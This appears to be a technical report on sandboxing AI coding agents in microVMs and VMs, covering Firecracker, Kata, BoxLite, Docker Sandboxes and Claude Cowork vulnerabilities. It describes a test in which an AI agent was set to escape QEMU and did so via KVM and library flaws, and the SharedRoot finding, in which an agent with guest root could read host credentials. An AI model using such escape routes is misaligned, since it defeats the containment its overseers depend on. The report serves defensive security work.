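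With a shared folder, the guest requests a file by name. The host has to interpret the name, follow any links, check permissions and make sure the result is still inside the folder, a check that VMware got wrong twice. With a virtual disk, the guest requests a numbered block, and the host reads the corresponding part of a single disk image. The guest's kernel works out which blocks belong to which file, so a mistake there damages only the guest's files.

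Users can still move files into a guest, for example by putting them on a disk image and attaching it before the guest starts. Many guests can share one base image while each writes to its own disk, so a company does not need to copy the operating system and tools for every agent.

Once the guest is running, the simplest way to exchange data with it is over the network. Lambda sends each request over an ordinary TCP/IP connection to a small program inside the guest, which replies over the same connection. Agache and colleagues accept that this is somewhat inefficient, but it uses a channel the guest already has, so no extra device is needed. An agent's repository can be transferred the same way, through a Git server or a file-copying program.

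A user can also stop the guest and read its disk from the host. However, if the host's kernel mounts the disk directly, it has to interpret a filesystem that a hostile guest may have corrupted, much as in the 2007 Xen case. Reading the disk inside another disposable guest avoids exposing the host.

Copying works well for a single bug fix, because the repository goes in once and a patch comes out. It is more annoying in a long session where a developer and an agent both edit the project. Each has a separate copy, so every change needs another transfer and sometimes a merge. Firecracker leaves this work to its users so that the host does not have to interpret the guest's file requests.

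### Devices added since 2018

Firecracker's list of devices has grown. Early releases supported vsock, and a later release before version 1.0 added a memory balloon, which the host uses to reclaim memory from a guest. Most of the recent changes concern performance or flexible use of memory. In December 2025, version 1.14.0 added two memory devices and improved the balloon. Version 1.15.0 added a clock device in March 2026. Version 1.16.0 added a preview of attaching devices to a running guest in June.

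| Device or feature | Added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Virtio network card | Launch | Carry packets |
| Virtio disk | Launch | Store the operating system and files |
| Serial port | Launch | Show a text console |
| One-button keyboard | Launch | Let the guest shut down |
| Vsock | Before 1.0 | Connect host and guest programs without a network |
| Memory balloon | Before 1.0 | Return unused memory to the host |
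| PCI transport, optional | 2025 | Speed up disk and network access |
| Virtio-pmem | December 2025 | Present a host file to the guest as persistent memory |
| Virtio-mem | December 2025 | Add or remove memory while the guest runs |
| VMClock | March 2026 | Help the guest correct its clock after an interruption |
| Device hotplug, in preview | June 2026 | Add or remove disks, persistent memory and network cards while the guest runs |

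None of these additions shares a host directory or brings back hardware like the floppy drive. They mainly help companies that run many guests on each server, but agents can benefit too. For example, a guest might start with little memory and receive more when the agent compiles a large program.

PCI is the most striking addition because Agache and colleagues had listed its absence among Firecracker's distinguishing features. PCI support is optional, and the older, simpler way of connecting devices remains the default. Operators who want the smallest attack surface can leave PCI off, but they give up some speed.

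### Firecracker's published flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted five published vulnerabilities in Firecracker up to May 2026. Three date from before 2021. One could make the serial port use more and more of the host's memory, and the developers fixed it by limiting the port's buffer to 64 bytes. Another was a buffer overflow in vsock that might have allowed an escape. The third could disrupt only the guest.

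The first of the 2026 flaws let a user on the host trick the jailer into overwriting other files there, according to the official record reproduced in Lutra Security's *Arbitrary Host File Overwrite via Symlink in Firecracker Jailer* (2026). Versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fixed the problem by making the jailer refuse links where it copies Firecracker's program file. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defense in case someone escapes from the microVM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify the flaw as an escape, which seems too strong because a guest alone could not use it. The attacker also needed an account on the host and write access to the jailer's directories.

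The second flaw was more serious. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published in April, reports that the PCI transport could write outside its intended area of memory. A guest with root access could crash Firecracker and, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might be able to run code on the host. Anthropic reported the flaw, and Amazon fixed it in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. Amazon said that none of its own services were affected. Operators who couldn't upgrade could turn PCI off, though this reduced speed somewhat.

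Firecracker 1.14.4, released in April, included other fixes to new features. One stopped a guest from keeping access to memory that Firecracker had unplugged and treated as freed. Another limited the size of the statistics that a guest could send through the balloon device.

The two flaws that might have let a guest take over the host were in vsock and PCI, neither of which was on the launch announcement's list. Two cases are not many, but they fit the idea that each new device adds code for a hostile guest to attack. Both flaws were memory errors of a kind that Rust normally prevents.

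Other sandboxes had similar numbers of published flaws. For the two years to May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted two each for Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, three for gVisor, which handles most of a program's system calls outside the host's kernel, and four for runc, which runs ordinary containers. A fifth program, libkrun, had none, but they refused to rank it because nobody seemed to have looked hard for flaws. The same caution applies to some extent to Firecracker, because none of the three microVM monitors in the comparison had a continuous public fuzzing programme, which would feed them malformed input to find bugs.

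The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years. Most would not help a Firecracker guest escape, because the guest has its own kernel and can reach only a small part of the host's. Still, much of the remaining risk probably lies in the host kernel.

### The kernel and processor underneath

A guest may be able to escape without exploiting a bug in Firecracker. It can attack KVM, or the host's networking code, as in the PwnEscape breakout. The jailer offers limited help against these attacks because it relies on the host's kernel to enforce its restrictions.

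The processor is another shared component. To save time, processors predict which instructions will be needed and start them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but may leave traces in caches and other internal buffers, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out secret data. Spectre is the best-known family of such attacks. Another family, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), reads leftover data from buffers inside a processor core. Both can leak data across the boundary between virtual machines.

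Agache and colleagues counted these among the attacks Firecracker should withstand, and recommended several host settings. They advised operators to disable simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share a processor core, and to enable the kernel's defences. They recognized that some operators would skip measures that reduced performance.

Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested this protection on an Intel server with Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. They ran known demonstration attacks between ordinary programs and between microVMs, with various defences on and off. Firecracker itself made little difference to whether the attacks worked. One MDS attack worked between two microVMs but failed between ordinary programs, probably because of how virtual machines handle memory addresses. Some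 Spectre attacks still worked with the recommended defences on, including one type that worked even with multithreading turned off.

The researchers made a stronger case that Amazon's setup guide was inadequate than that Amazon's customers were in danger. The guide did not explicitly tell operators to enable the kernel's MDS protection, but most Linux distributions enable it by default. Amazon's security team told the researchers that additional measures protected its services. The team agreed that Firecracker provides no protection of this kind by itself and planned to update the guide.

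For agents, the risk depends on who else uses the machine. A cloud company that runs many customers' agents on one processor has to worry about leaks between them. A developer who runs a single agent on a laptop has no other customers to protect, but the host may still hold passwords and keys in memory. Turning off multithreading can reduce a processor's capacity by up to 30%, according to Weissman and colleagues. A cloud company that did this could serve fewer customers with the same hardware.

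### The Trail of Bits test

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how, in August 2026, Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber the task of breaking out of a QEMU virtual machine and reading a file on the host. The agent worked largely alone, for about 12 hours in the longest run described. By Dinaburg's count, it succeeded in three successive configurations. In the first, it used a recently disclosed KVM flaw, though its attack froze the host before it could read the file. After Dinaburg updated the kernel, the agent escaped through known flaws in a networking library. He then built the latest QEMU and networking library from source with only the features he needed, and the agent escaped again using flaws in QEMU, the library and KVM, several of them previously unknown.

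Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host through flaws in the Linux kernel but did not escape. The tl;dr sec newsletter's summary, *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, called Firecracker the only environment the agent failed to escape.

The result supports Firecracker's design, but it is a single test by one person on one computer. Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's defences against processor attacks. The agent tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable, so the setting probably did not decide the outcome. He had also started the agent on the host and given it a connection into the guest, because he expected its attempts to crash the virtual machine. An agent that started inside the guest might have found it harder to learn which software the host was running. Dinaburg thought he could check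 the final attack for cheating, but starting on the host still gave the agent an advantage that a contained agent should not have.

The post gives few details of the Firecracker run, including how long it lasted. Dinaburg thought the agent might have escaped with more time. A frozen host is also a failure of containment in a limited sense, since it stops everything else on the machine. Models have also improved. tl;dr sec, whose author works with OpenAI, described the newly released GPT-6 Astra as more than a small improvement on the 5.6 generation. A few months later, PwnEscape showed that people could escape from Firecracker through the host's kernel.

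Firecracker was harder to attack because it does not contain QEMU's emulators or use the networking library that failed in the second and third configurations. It hands packets to the host's kernel instead, which removes one set of possible flaws but leaves the guest exposed to another. One virtual machine did work in the test, so Schneier's (2026) summary in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, "It won't work", is too sweeping. Dinaburg concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough and recommended Firecracker as a start. OpenAI later required microVMs after a security incident of its own.

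### Patch delay

Some readers replied, with good reason, that the test showed a need for faster patching more than a failure of virtual machines. The first two configurations had flaws that developers had already fixed, and so did the kernel that the agent froze in the Firecracker run. Even the third attack depended partly on a KVM flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed but Debian 12, the host's version of Linux, had not. A fully current kernel would have blocked that attack.

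It might not have stopped the agent for long. The third attack also used flaws that had no patch, and the agent had found others it did not need. Faster updates would have removed the easy routes, while a smaller monitor reduces the number of unknown flaws. The test gives some support to both measures.

Debian 12 was a particularly poor choice. It was no longer the current stable release, and its maintainers keep older versions of programs and copy in selected fixes, which users like because their software rarely changes unexpectedly. But the maintainers can miss a fix that nobody has labelled as a security fix, as happened with both the networking library and KVM. Anyone can then find the flaw by studying the original fix in the public source code. This used to take a skilled person's time, which gave slow distributions some protection. An agent that can do it in hours makes the delay more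 dangerous.

Products built on microVMs can also be slow to adopt security fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the monitors' developers usually published a fix on the same day they announced a flaw. This is little evidence of how quickly they work, because they normally keep a flaw quiet until the fix is ready. Products varied much more in how long they took to adopt new versions. The Arrakis sandbox had not changed its version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025, more than 15 months earlier. E2B's self-hosted product used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, which had the PCI flaw that Amazon had fixed in April, though the flaw mattered only with PCI switched on. Customers of E2B's hosted service could not tell which version they were getting.

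According to Agache and colleagues, Amazon doesn't patch Lambda's servers in place, because it had learned from long experience that software on a large fleet gradually becomes inconsistent. Instead, it shuts servers down and starts replacements from an updated image, then checks that the change has reached the whole fleet. The 12-hour limit on each microVM presumably helps, since no customer's work can delay a replacement for long.

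A developer with one laptop has no spare machines, so updating the host's kernel normally means restarting the laptop and interrupting the agent, which is tempting to put off during a long job. Dinaburg recommended using a distribution that delivers updates quickly, limiting how long agents run, and creating a fresh environment for each use. Short sessions would also make it easier to restart the host, but the developer would then have to save the agent's work outside the guest before each restart.

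## Shared directories in Kata Containers and BoxLite

Firecracker gives each guest a disk and leaves users to copy files in and out, while Kata Containers and BoxLite share directories with the guest. Kata, an open-source project, runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines so that containerized software gets its own kernel. The host prepares the container's files, so the guest needs a way to access them. BoxLite also runs containers in small virtual machines, and developers can build it into their own programs. It is meant for untrusted code, including code that AI agents write. Both projects share directories through virtio-fs, and in 2026 both disclosed serious flaws in their use of it.

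### One file request, step by step

Suppose an agent runs a program in the guest that reads the file "app.py" from the folder "src" in a shared project directory.

The program asks the guest's kernel to open the file. The kernel checks whether the program's user may read it, as it would for a file on an ordinary disk. If the program asks to write, the kernel also checks whether the guest mounted the directory as read-only.

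The guest's kernel doesn't have the file, so its virtio-fs driver turns the request into FUSE messages for the host. FUSE is a protocol that lets an ordinary program provide a file system. The driver looks up one part of the path at a time. It first looks up "src" in the shared directory, and the host returns a number that identifies that folder. The driver then looks up "app.py" in the folder with that number. Finally, it sends requests to open the file and read some of its contents.

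Each message passes through a virtio queue in shared memory. The host's device code has to check that the guest's buffers lie within the guest's memory and have valid lengths, but it does not check whether the guest should have access to the file.

The host's file server makes that decision. On Linux this is often a separate program called virtiofsd, but some monitors have a file server built in. The server finds the folder that the number stands for and looks up the name there. It has to refuse names that lead somewhere else, avoid following links out of the shared directory, and reject writes to anything read-only. It then asks the host's kernel for the file, and the kernel applies the permissions of the server's process. A server running as an ordinary user can therefore open only files that user can access, while the kernel allows a server running as root almost any access.

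The host's kernel fetches the data from disk or memory. The server sends it back through the queue, and the guest's kernel passes it to the program. When the program closes the file, the guest's kernel sends another message so the host can close it too.

| Step | Who checks what | If the attacker has guest root |
|---|---|---|
| Program asks for the file | The guest's kernel checks the user's permissions and any read-only mount | The check is worthless |
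| Driver writes the messages | The guest's driver sends only well-formed requests | The check is worthless |
| Messages cross the queue | The host's device code checks buffer addresses and lengths | The check still works |
| Server finds the file | The host's file server checks names, links and write access | The check still works if the code is correct |
| Host's kernel opens the file | The host's kernel checks the server's own permissions | The check still works, but stops little if the server is root |
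| Data returns to the program | The guest's kernel decides which program receives it | The check is worthless, but the host loses nothing more |

An attacker with guest root can bypass the guest's driver, take over the virtual device and write messages directly. The file server therefore has to handle requests that an uncompromised kernel would never send.

Virtiofsd normally has a second layer of protection against its own bugs. It filters its own system calls and drops its access to all host files outside the shared directory, so a bad path cannot reach the rest of the disk.

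### Links, nested mounts and changing paths

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file. With virtio-fs, the server sends this path to the guest's kernel, which is supposed to follow the link by looking up the path among the guest's own files. A link to the system's password file then leads to the guest's password file, which is harmless. If a program on the host follows the same link, it reaches the host's password file.

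A guest can create links in any shared directory it can write to, so host programs other than the file server also need to handle links safely. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, had this problem in its command for copying files between host and guest. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of the product's published flaws, a hostile guest could plant a link, and when the user next copied something, the command might read or overwrite a file elsewhere on the host with the user's permissions.

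Hard links are harder to spot. A hard link is a second, equal name for the same file, so there is no path to follow or refuse. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that if a file in the shared directory is hard-linked to a file outside it, the agent can change both. Docker's access rules don't prevent this because they check only the path the agent used. Some package managers save disk space by hard-linking one stored copy of a library into several projects, so an agent working on one project could in principle alter the library in the others.

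A shared directory may also have another file system mounted inside it, such as a network drive. Sharing the directory can then expose the drive too, perhaps without the user realizing it. The guest may also confuse two files on different file systems, because Linux identifies a file by a number that is unique only within its own file system. To prevent this, the server has to keep track of where one file system ends and another begins.

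The most persistent problem is the gap between checking a path and using it. A program may confirm that a path lies inside the shared directory and then ask the kernel to open it. If the guest replaces a folder along the path with a link between the check and the opening, the kernel opens something the program never checked. A related flaw in Docker's code for unpacking archives, disclosed in August 2026, did not depend on timing. According to stack.watch, the code decided where each file would go by examining the path as text, but the operating system then followed links that the archive had created. VMware's shared-folder checks had also failed because they examined a name before it reached its final form.

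A safer server can keep the shared directory open and move down from it one folder at a time, refusing links, instead of relying on the text of a path. Since 2020, Linux has also had a system call that makes the kernel keep a lookup inside a given directory. Using it follows Wojtczuk's advice, given after the VirtualBox flaw, to use the operating system's own confinement where possible.

### Kata's file server ran as root

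In August 2026 Kata's developers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with root in the guest become root on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a configuration in which Kata ran virtiofsd as root with virtiofsd's own confinement switched off. Virtiofsd also accepted a name that pointed outside the shared directory, so a guest could place a link in a sensitive part of the host and eventually run code there as root.

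The entry rates the flaw as critical, at 9.2 out of 10. Version 3.31.0 fixed it, and the database marks every earlier version as affected. But the description covers only one way of running virtio-fs under runtime-rs, the newer version of Kata's runtime, so many installations of those earlier versions were probably safe.

Better checking of the name would have prevented the escape. If virtiofsd had kept its restricted view of the disk, the bad name would not have given the attacker access to anything useful. If virtiofsd had run as an ordinary user, the attacker could still have damaged that user's files but would not have gained root so easily. Runtime-rs is written in Rust, but Rust's memory protections did not help because the mistake was not a memory error.

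The severity score treats root access in the guest as a significant obstacle for the attacker, but AI agents often have that access already. Docker, for example, lets agents in its sandboxes run commands as root and relies on the hypervisor to contain them. An attacker who takes over such an agent can therefore run commands as root too.

### Kata's deployment settings

Two weeks earlier, Kata had disclosed another flaw, this one in its default configuration rather than in the file server. Kata often runs under Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers. Kubernetes users run containers in groups called pods and can attach settings to each pod. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), an entry in another public vulnerability database, explains that Kata's default configuration let anyone who could create a pod use these settings to add options to the command that started virtiofsd. An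 attacker could use those options to share the host's entire file system, then read or write any file on it from inside the guest.

Kata fixed the flaw in version 3.31.0. The official record classifies it as argument injection, a kind of implementation flaw, but it also has a lot in common with excess authority, because the file server worked as configured and Kata had let the wrong people choose which directory it shared. The whole-disk share in Claude Cowork's Mac version raises a similar question about how much a file server should share.

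The flaw's severity depends on who can create pods. If only a company's own administrators can, the flaw gives them little they didn't already have. It is much more serious on a service that lets customers submit their own pods, or when an agent has permission to start pods. An agent that can only run code inside an existing guest cannot use the flaw by itself.

Severity ratings for the flaw vary widely. Kata's advisory scored it 5.8 (medium), the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.9 (critical), and Red Hat rated it important. Kata used a newer scoring system that rates harm to the vulnerable component separately from harm to other systems. Its advisory recorded severe harm to other systems but none to the component, which produces a surprisingly low score. The August flaw also gave attackers control of the host, but its score included both kinds of harm and came to 9.2. An operator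 who relied on Kata's ratings and patched only critical flaws might have left the flaw scored 5.8 open.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it. But a statistical forecast in late October put the chance of real exploitation over the next month at about 0.6%.

The setting presumably existed so users could tune the file server for their own workloads. Administrators could do that tuning for them, or Kata could accept only a short list of harmless options. Either change would inconvenience a few demanding users, but most people who create pods never touch the file server's options.

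### Why projects loosen the file server

OSV's entry does not explain why Kata ran virtiofsd as root without confinement, but there are some ordinary reasons to give a file server more privilege.

File ownership is one difficulty with running the file server as an ordinary user. A container's files may belong to several users, such as root, a database account and a web server account. A file server running as root can create files for any of them. If it runs as an ordinary user, everything it creates normally belongs to that user, and software that checks ownership may stop working. Mapping one set of users to another can help, but it takes more setup.

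Another is the number of open files. A server that keeps each file open doesn't have to look up its path again, which is fast and avoids the gap between checking a path and using it. However, operating systems limit how many files a process can have open. In *File Handle Exhaustion Issue with com.apple.Virtualization.VirtualMachine in VZ Environment*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user quotes a Docker engineer about a failure on Macs, where Apple's virtualization software can act as the file server and hold files open for the guest. When a container stops, the guest's kernel sends messages that the host can close its files. Apple's software did not seem to act on them reliably, so open files piled up until the Mac reached its limit, and only restarting Docker cleared them.

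That was an accident, but a hostile guest could hold files open deliberately. A server can prevent this by closing files and reopening them later. Reopening them by path brings back the risk that the path has changed. Linux also lets a program reopen a file by a permanent identifier, which is quicker and doesn't involve a path, but this requires a privilege that lets the server open any file on the same file system, regardless of the usual permissions. A developer who wants to confine the server tightly may have to give up caching, and therefore some speed, or accept that a guest can use up the host's resources.

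gVisor's developers faced a similar choice. The part of gVisor that handles a container's system calls is a substitute kernel called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. Originally the Sentry could not open files on the host. It had to ask a separate process, the Gofer, to open each one and hand it over. An attacker who broke into the Sentry would still have had to get past the Gofer, but the constant messages between the two processes made some file-heavy work slow. Programs that open thousands of small files suffered most, and building software or installing packages often involves exactly that.

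In 2023 the developers introduced directfs, which is now the default. The Gofer gives the Sentry an open handle to the container's directory, and the Sentry opens the files below it without going through the Gofer again. The developers had to let the Sentry make more system calls, but they require it to refuse symbolic links when it opens a file. Operators can switch directfs off.

The change probably does not expose many more files, because the Gofer would already have opened anything in the container's directory on request. The greater risk is that an attacker who takes over the Sentry can reach more of the host kernel's file-handling code. This may be a reasonable trade-off for coding agents, which build software constantly.

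### BoxLite's read-only directories

BoxLite lets users mark a shared directory as read-only. A developer might do this for configuration files or installed libraries, which an agent needs to use but has no reason to change. GCVE's *GHSA-G6WW-W5J2-R7X3* (2026), an advisory from May, reports that code in the sandbox could write to read-only directories anyway.

BoxLite runs its virtual machines with the libkrun library. The libkrun function it used had no read-only option for shared directories, so the host gave the guest write access to all of them. To mount a directory as read-only, BoxLite used its own program inside the guest. The host's log recorded the directory as read-only, although nothing on the host enforced this.

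Code in the container could undo the restriction because BoxLite had given it all 41 Linux capabilities, the separate powers into which the kernel divides root's authority. One of them allows a process to change how directories are mounted. A comment in BoxLite's code described the choice as "maximum compatibility but reduced security isolation". The read-only rule existed only at the first step of the file request traced above, in the guest's kernel, where an attacker with enough privileges can remove it. BoxLite had not passed the rule to the host's file server, which could have enforced it.

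Researchers at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab found the flaw with help from an automated discovery tool and rated it 10.0, the maximum. They argued that an attacker could plant code in a shared library or configuration file and wait for the host to run it. This is plausible for the directories that developers usually share with agents. Someone who had shared only a folder of documents would risk losing or corrupting them, but not losing control of the computer.

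BoxLite fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0, released on April 29, about three weeks before the advisory appeared. That version uses a newer libkrun that accepts a read-only option, so the virtual device on the host now rejects writes whatever the guest does. Containers also receive only the 14 capabilities that Docker grants by default. A third change blocks a related route from the guest to host sockets when the user has disabled the network. There was no workaround for older versions.

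The change to the virtual device matters most because it enforces the read-only rule on the host. Removing capabilities stops the known attack, but an attacker who found a flaw in the guest's kernel could get them back. Enforcing the rule on the host takes nothing away from honest users, who had asked for a read-only directory. Removing capabilities may break some software, such as tools that need to mount file systems, which is probably why BoxLite had granted so many before.

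Docker disclosed nearly the same mistake in August. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) records the flaw in Docker Sandboxes versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0. When a user added a read-only directory to a running sandbox, Docker enforced the restriction only where the directory appeared in the agent's container. The same directory remained writable at another location inside the guest, and code in the guest could write to it there without special privileges. Robbe Van Roey of Aikido Security found the problem.

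Docker rated its flaw 5.7 (medium), although a very similar flaw in BoxLite had received 10.0. Docker counted only the unauthorized writing, while the Tencent researchers also counted what an attacker might do with it later. Neither method is unreasonable, but readers can't use the two scores to compare the products.

### Docker Sandboxes in September 2026

On September 15, Docker (2026) announced two more flaws in Docker Sandboxes, both involving paths that changed after the host first handled them. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) gives the details.

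The more serious flaw, CVE-2026-77179, was in the virtio-fs file server on Macs. To reopen a file that had been removed, the server used a stored path and followed any symbolic links in it. A guest that had changed the path in the meantime could read or alter files elsewhere on the Mac, with the permissions of the account running the virtual machine. The flaw, which Docker rated critical (9.4), affected versions from 0.28.0 until the fix in 0.42.0. Docker had said in its documentation since March that the product did not follow links leading outside the shared directory.

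The other flaw, CVE-2026-79994, affected a feature that lets the guest connect to Unix sockets in the shared directory. A Unix socket is a file-like object that programs on the same computer use to communicate. The host checked that the socket was in the right place and then connected to it by name, which left time for the guest to redirect the path. The guest could then connect to other programs' sockets on the host and use whatever those programs offered. Docker rated this flaw 8.7, or high, and fixed it in the same version. Docker knew of no attacks that used either flaw.

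Docker released the fix on September 7, eight days before the announcement. It advised users who couldn't update to avoid writable shared directories and use clone mode. In this mode, the host shares the developer's Git repository read-only, and the agent works on a private copy inside the guest. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides which to keep.

Clone mode prevents an agent from changing the original project, but it works only with Git repositories, and the developer no longer sees each edit as the agent makes it. The agent can also still read everything in the repository's folder, including files that Git ignores, where developers often keep passwords. The protection also depends on the host enforcing the read-only rule, which Docker failed to do for some directories until August. A user who wants to share nothing can start a sandbox without any project directory,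 but this requires extra copying.

Docker tightened its path handling further in its November releases (Docker, 2026). The copying command stopped following links out of shared directories, and a sandbox won't start if the path of a saved shared directory now leads to a different location. The second change can also block legitimate users, such as a developer who moves a large project to another disk and leaves a symbolic link in its old place, because the sandbox can't easily distinguish this from an attack. Docker advises restoring the original path, or copying out any files worth keeping and then removing and recreating the sandbox.

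## Claude Cowork's virtual machine on the desktop

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine with shared folders, as Docker Sandboxes does. Docker Sandboxes is for developers, who usually know what a symbolic link or a Git repository is, but Anthropic built Cowork for office workers who may never have opened a command line. They choose a folder, describe the result they want and leave the agent to produce it. Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview* describes the agent as reading, organizing and creating files directly in the user's folders. Cowork can also divide a large job among sub-agents that work at the same time.

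Some people at the investment firm Airtree already used Claude Code, but the firm told Anthropic in an interview that the terminal was a barrier for everyone else. Airtree's staff now use Cowork to prepare for board meetings. The agent reads a company's files on Google Drive, searches Slack and looks up recent news about competitors.

Claude Code relies partly on its users to approve risky commands. Anthropic doubted that this would work for Cowork, because people who can't read a shell command can't judge whether to allow it. The company wanted a boundary that would always apply and that users didn't have to understand, so it chose a virtual machine.

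### The design Anthropic published in May 2026

The guest is a complete Linux system with its own kernel, files and processes. It runs under Apple's Virtualization framework on Macs and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the guest in the first version of Cowork could use the folder the user had selected and a settings folder called .claude, and that "nothing else on the host is visible".

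Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last mode suits someone who wants the agent to edit documents but fears losing them. It may protect less than it appears to, since an agent that can write to a file can often replace everything in it. Companies can also limit which folders their employees share.

Anthropic warns other developers that the host must follow symbolic links before it checks a path. VMware's second shared-folder flaw came from doing similar steps in the wrong order.

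Cowork's credentials stay in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. The guest receives a token with limited permissions that works for one session and can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials. An attacker who takes over the guest can steal that token but should not get the credentials in the keychain.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still hold if an agent gained root in the guest. These are probably the hypervisor and the vsock connection between guest and host, since Anthropic says elsewhere that these two protect the shared folder. The guest enforces the other four. They probably include the network filter, the limits on system calls and the separate user account for each session, since Anthropic's documentation for administrators says the virtual machine enforces these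 three itself. Anthropic kept the four inner mechanisms minimal because it expected the outer two to provide most of the isolation.

This division makes the host's choice of devices very important. A hypervisor confines the guest to the memory and devices the host has given it. If one of those devices can read the user's whole disk, even a flawless hypervisor won't stop the guest from using it.

### Moving the agent loop and the tool servers

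The agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's next action and carries it out. In the first version of Cowork, it ran inside the guest as an ordinary Linux user. Anthropic saw this as a security advantage over Claude Code, which has a privileged process outside its sandbox that can run commands without the sandbox. A persuasive malicious prompt or a careless click may cause that process to do so. Cowork had no process with the authority to grant such an exception.

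Because the agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the machine failed to start. A developer might be able to repair a broken virtual machine, but most of Cowork's users probably could not, and the agent that might have helped them was unavailable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the guest. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, a guide for administrators from June 2026, explains that Claude can now keep using its file and web tools while the guest is down. Only shell commands and other code stop working, with the message "workspace unavailable".

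The virtual machine still restricts any code that Claude runs, so Anthropic considered the move's effect on security minimal. But the agent loop now runs outside the virtual machine, where it reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages from the host. A permission system in the desktop application decides which folders and websites the agent loop may use. If that system has a bug, an attacker could reach the host's files without breaking the hypervisor.

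Anthropic's experience gives some reason to worry about this. The company found that established hypervisors and system-call filters held up well across its products, while the parts it wrote itself tended to fail. The permission system is one of the parts it wrote. But a file tool offers only a few operations, which are much easier to check than arbitrary programs. The move's added risk seems reasonable in exchange for an agent that can still respond when the virtual machine fails, though "minimal" understates that risk a little.

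Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting AI models to other software and data. A local MCP server is a program on the user's computer that might let Claude search a database, for example. Inside the guest, these servers were hard to audit, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some could not work there at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host.

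A local MCP server on the host can normally do whatever the user can do, so an attacker who controls one, or persuades Claude to misuse it, may not need to escape the virtual machine. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software that people choose to install, and lets administrators turn them off on company computers. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security products, quotes Anthropic as saying it does not audit or manage any MCP server. Harmonic Security recommends that companies approve servers by launch command or address rather than by name, since users can name a server anything.

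| | First version | Agent loop on the host | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Guest | Host | Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and code | Guest | Guest | Anthropic's servers |
| Access to the user's folders | Folder shared with the guest | File tools on the host, and folders shared with the guest | Requests to the desktop application |
| Local MCP servers | Guest | Host | Do not run in the cloud sandbox |
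| If the virtual machine fails to start | Cowork stops | File and web tools continue | The user's computer needs no virtual machine |

The cloud sessions in the last column became the default in July 2026.

### The control channel on Windows

Because the agent loop runs outside the virtual machine, the host needs a way to run commands in the guest. On Windows, a background service passes these commands to the guest. In July 2026 the security company Armadin disclosed that this service did not check requests thoroughly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). The service verified that a request came from a program signed by Anthropic, but not which guest user the command would run as or whether the request changed the list of permitted websites. Someone who got past the signature check could therefore gain root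 access in the guest or remove the network restrictions. The service also trusted each program to stay within its own session.

Armadin reported the problem on March 20. Four days later, Anthropic replied that it did not qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Anthropic has a point, since the attack goes from host to guest, the opposite of what most people mean by an escape, and an attacker in that position can usually read the user's files anyway. However, the attacker does gain a place to work that the victim company's security software cannot inspect.

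A flaw in the Mac version also required an attacker to have code on the host, but this one received a public vulnerability listing, CVE-2026-7574. Before starting the guest, Claude Desktop checked that the guest's disk image existed and had the expected version label, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. The security company Rapid7 warns that an attacker could have changed the image to control the guest every time it started, with access to any folders the host shared. Rapid7 advises users to upgrade beyond version 1.2278.0.

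Neither repair should affect users much. A service can reject requests for root, and an application can compare a disk image with a known fingerprint, although checking a large image may slow the guest's startup.

### SharedRoot

On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI published a more serious finding in "SharedRoot: Escaping the Claude Cowork Sandbox". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *After OpenAI, Anthropic's AI Agent Raises Fresh 'Rogue AI' Concerns* describes Accomplish AI as an open-source desktop agent that runs mainly on the user's own computer. The researchers were therefore testing a competitor's product, which may bias how they compare the risks of different designs but doesn't make their test less informative.

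Researchers found that the Mac version of Cowork gave its guest a writable virtio-fs share of the host's file system that covered far more than the folder the user had chosen. Only root in the guest was supposed to be able to open the share. The agent's code ran as an ordinary user and normally saw just the chosen folder.

This restriction no longer applied once an agent had root access in the guest. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the agent could then reach anything the logged-in Mac user could reach, including cloud credentials and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other computers. Cowork's own credentials were kept in the keychain, but that did not protect these other secrets, because many programs store them in ordinary files.

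In a demonstration, the researchers connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac. Oren Yomtov, Accomplish AI's principal security researcher, said that no permission prompt appeared.

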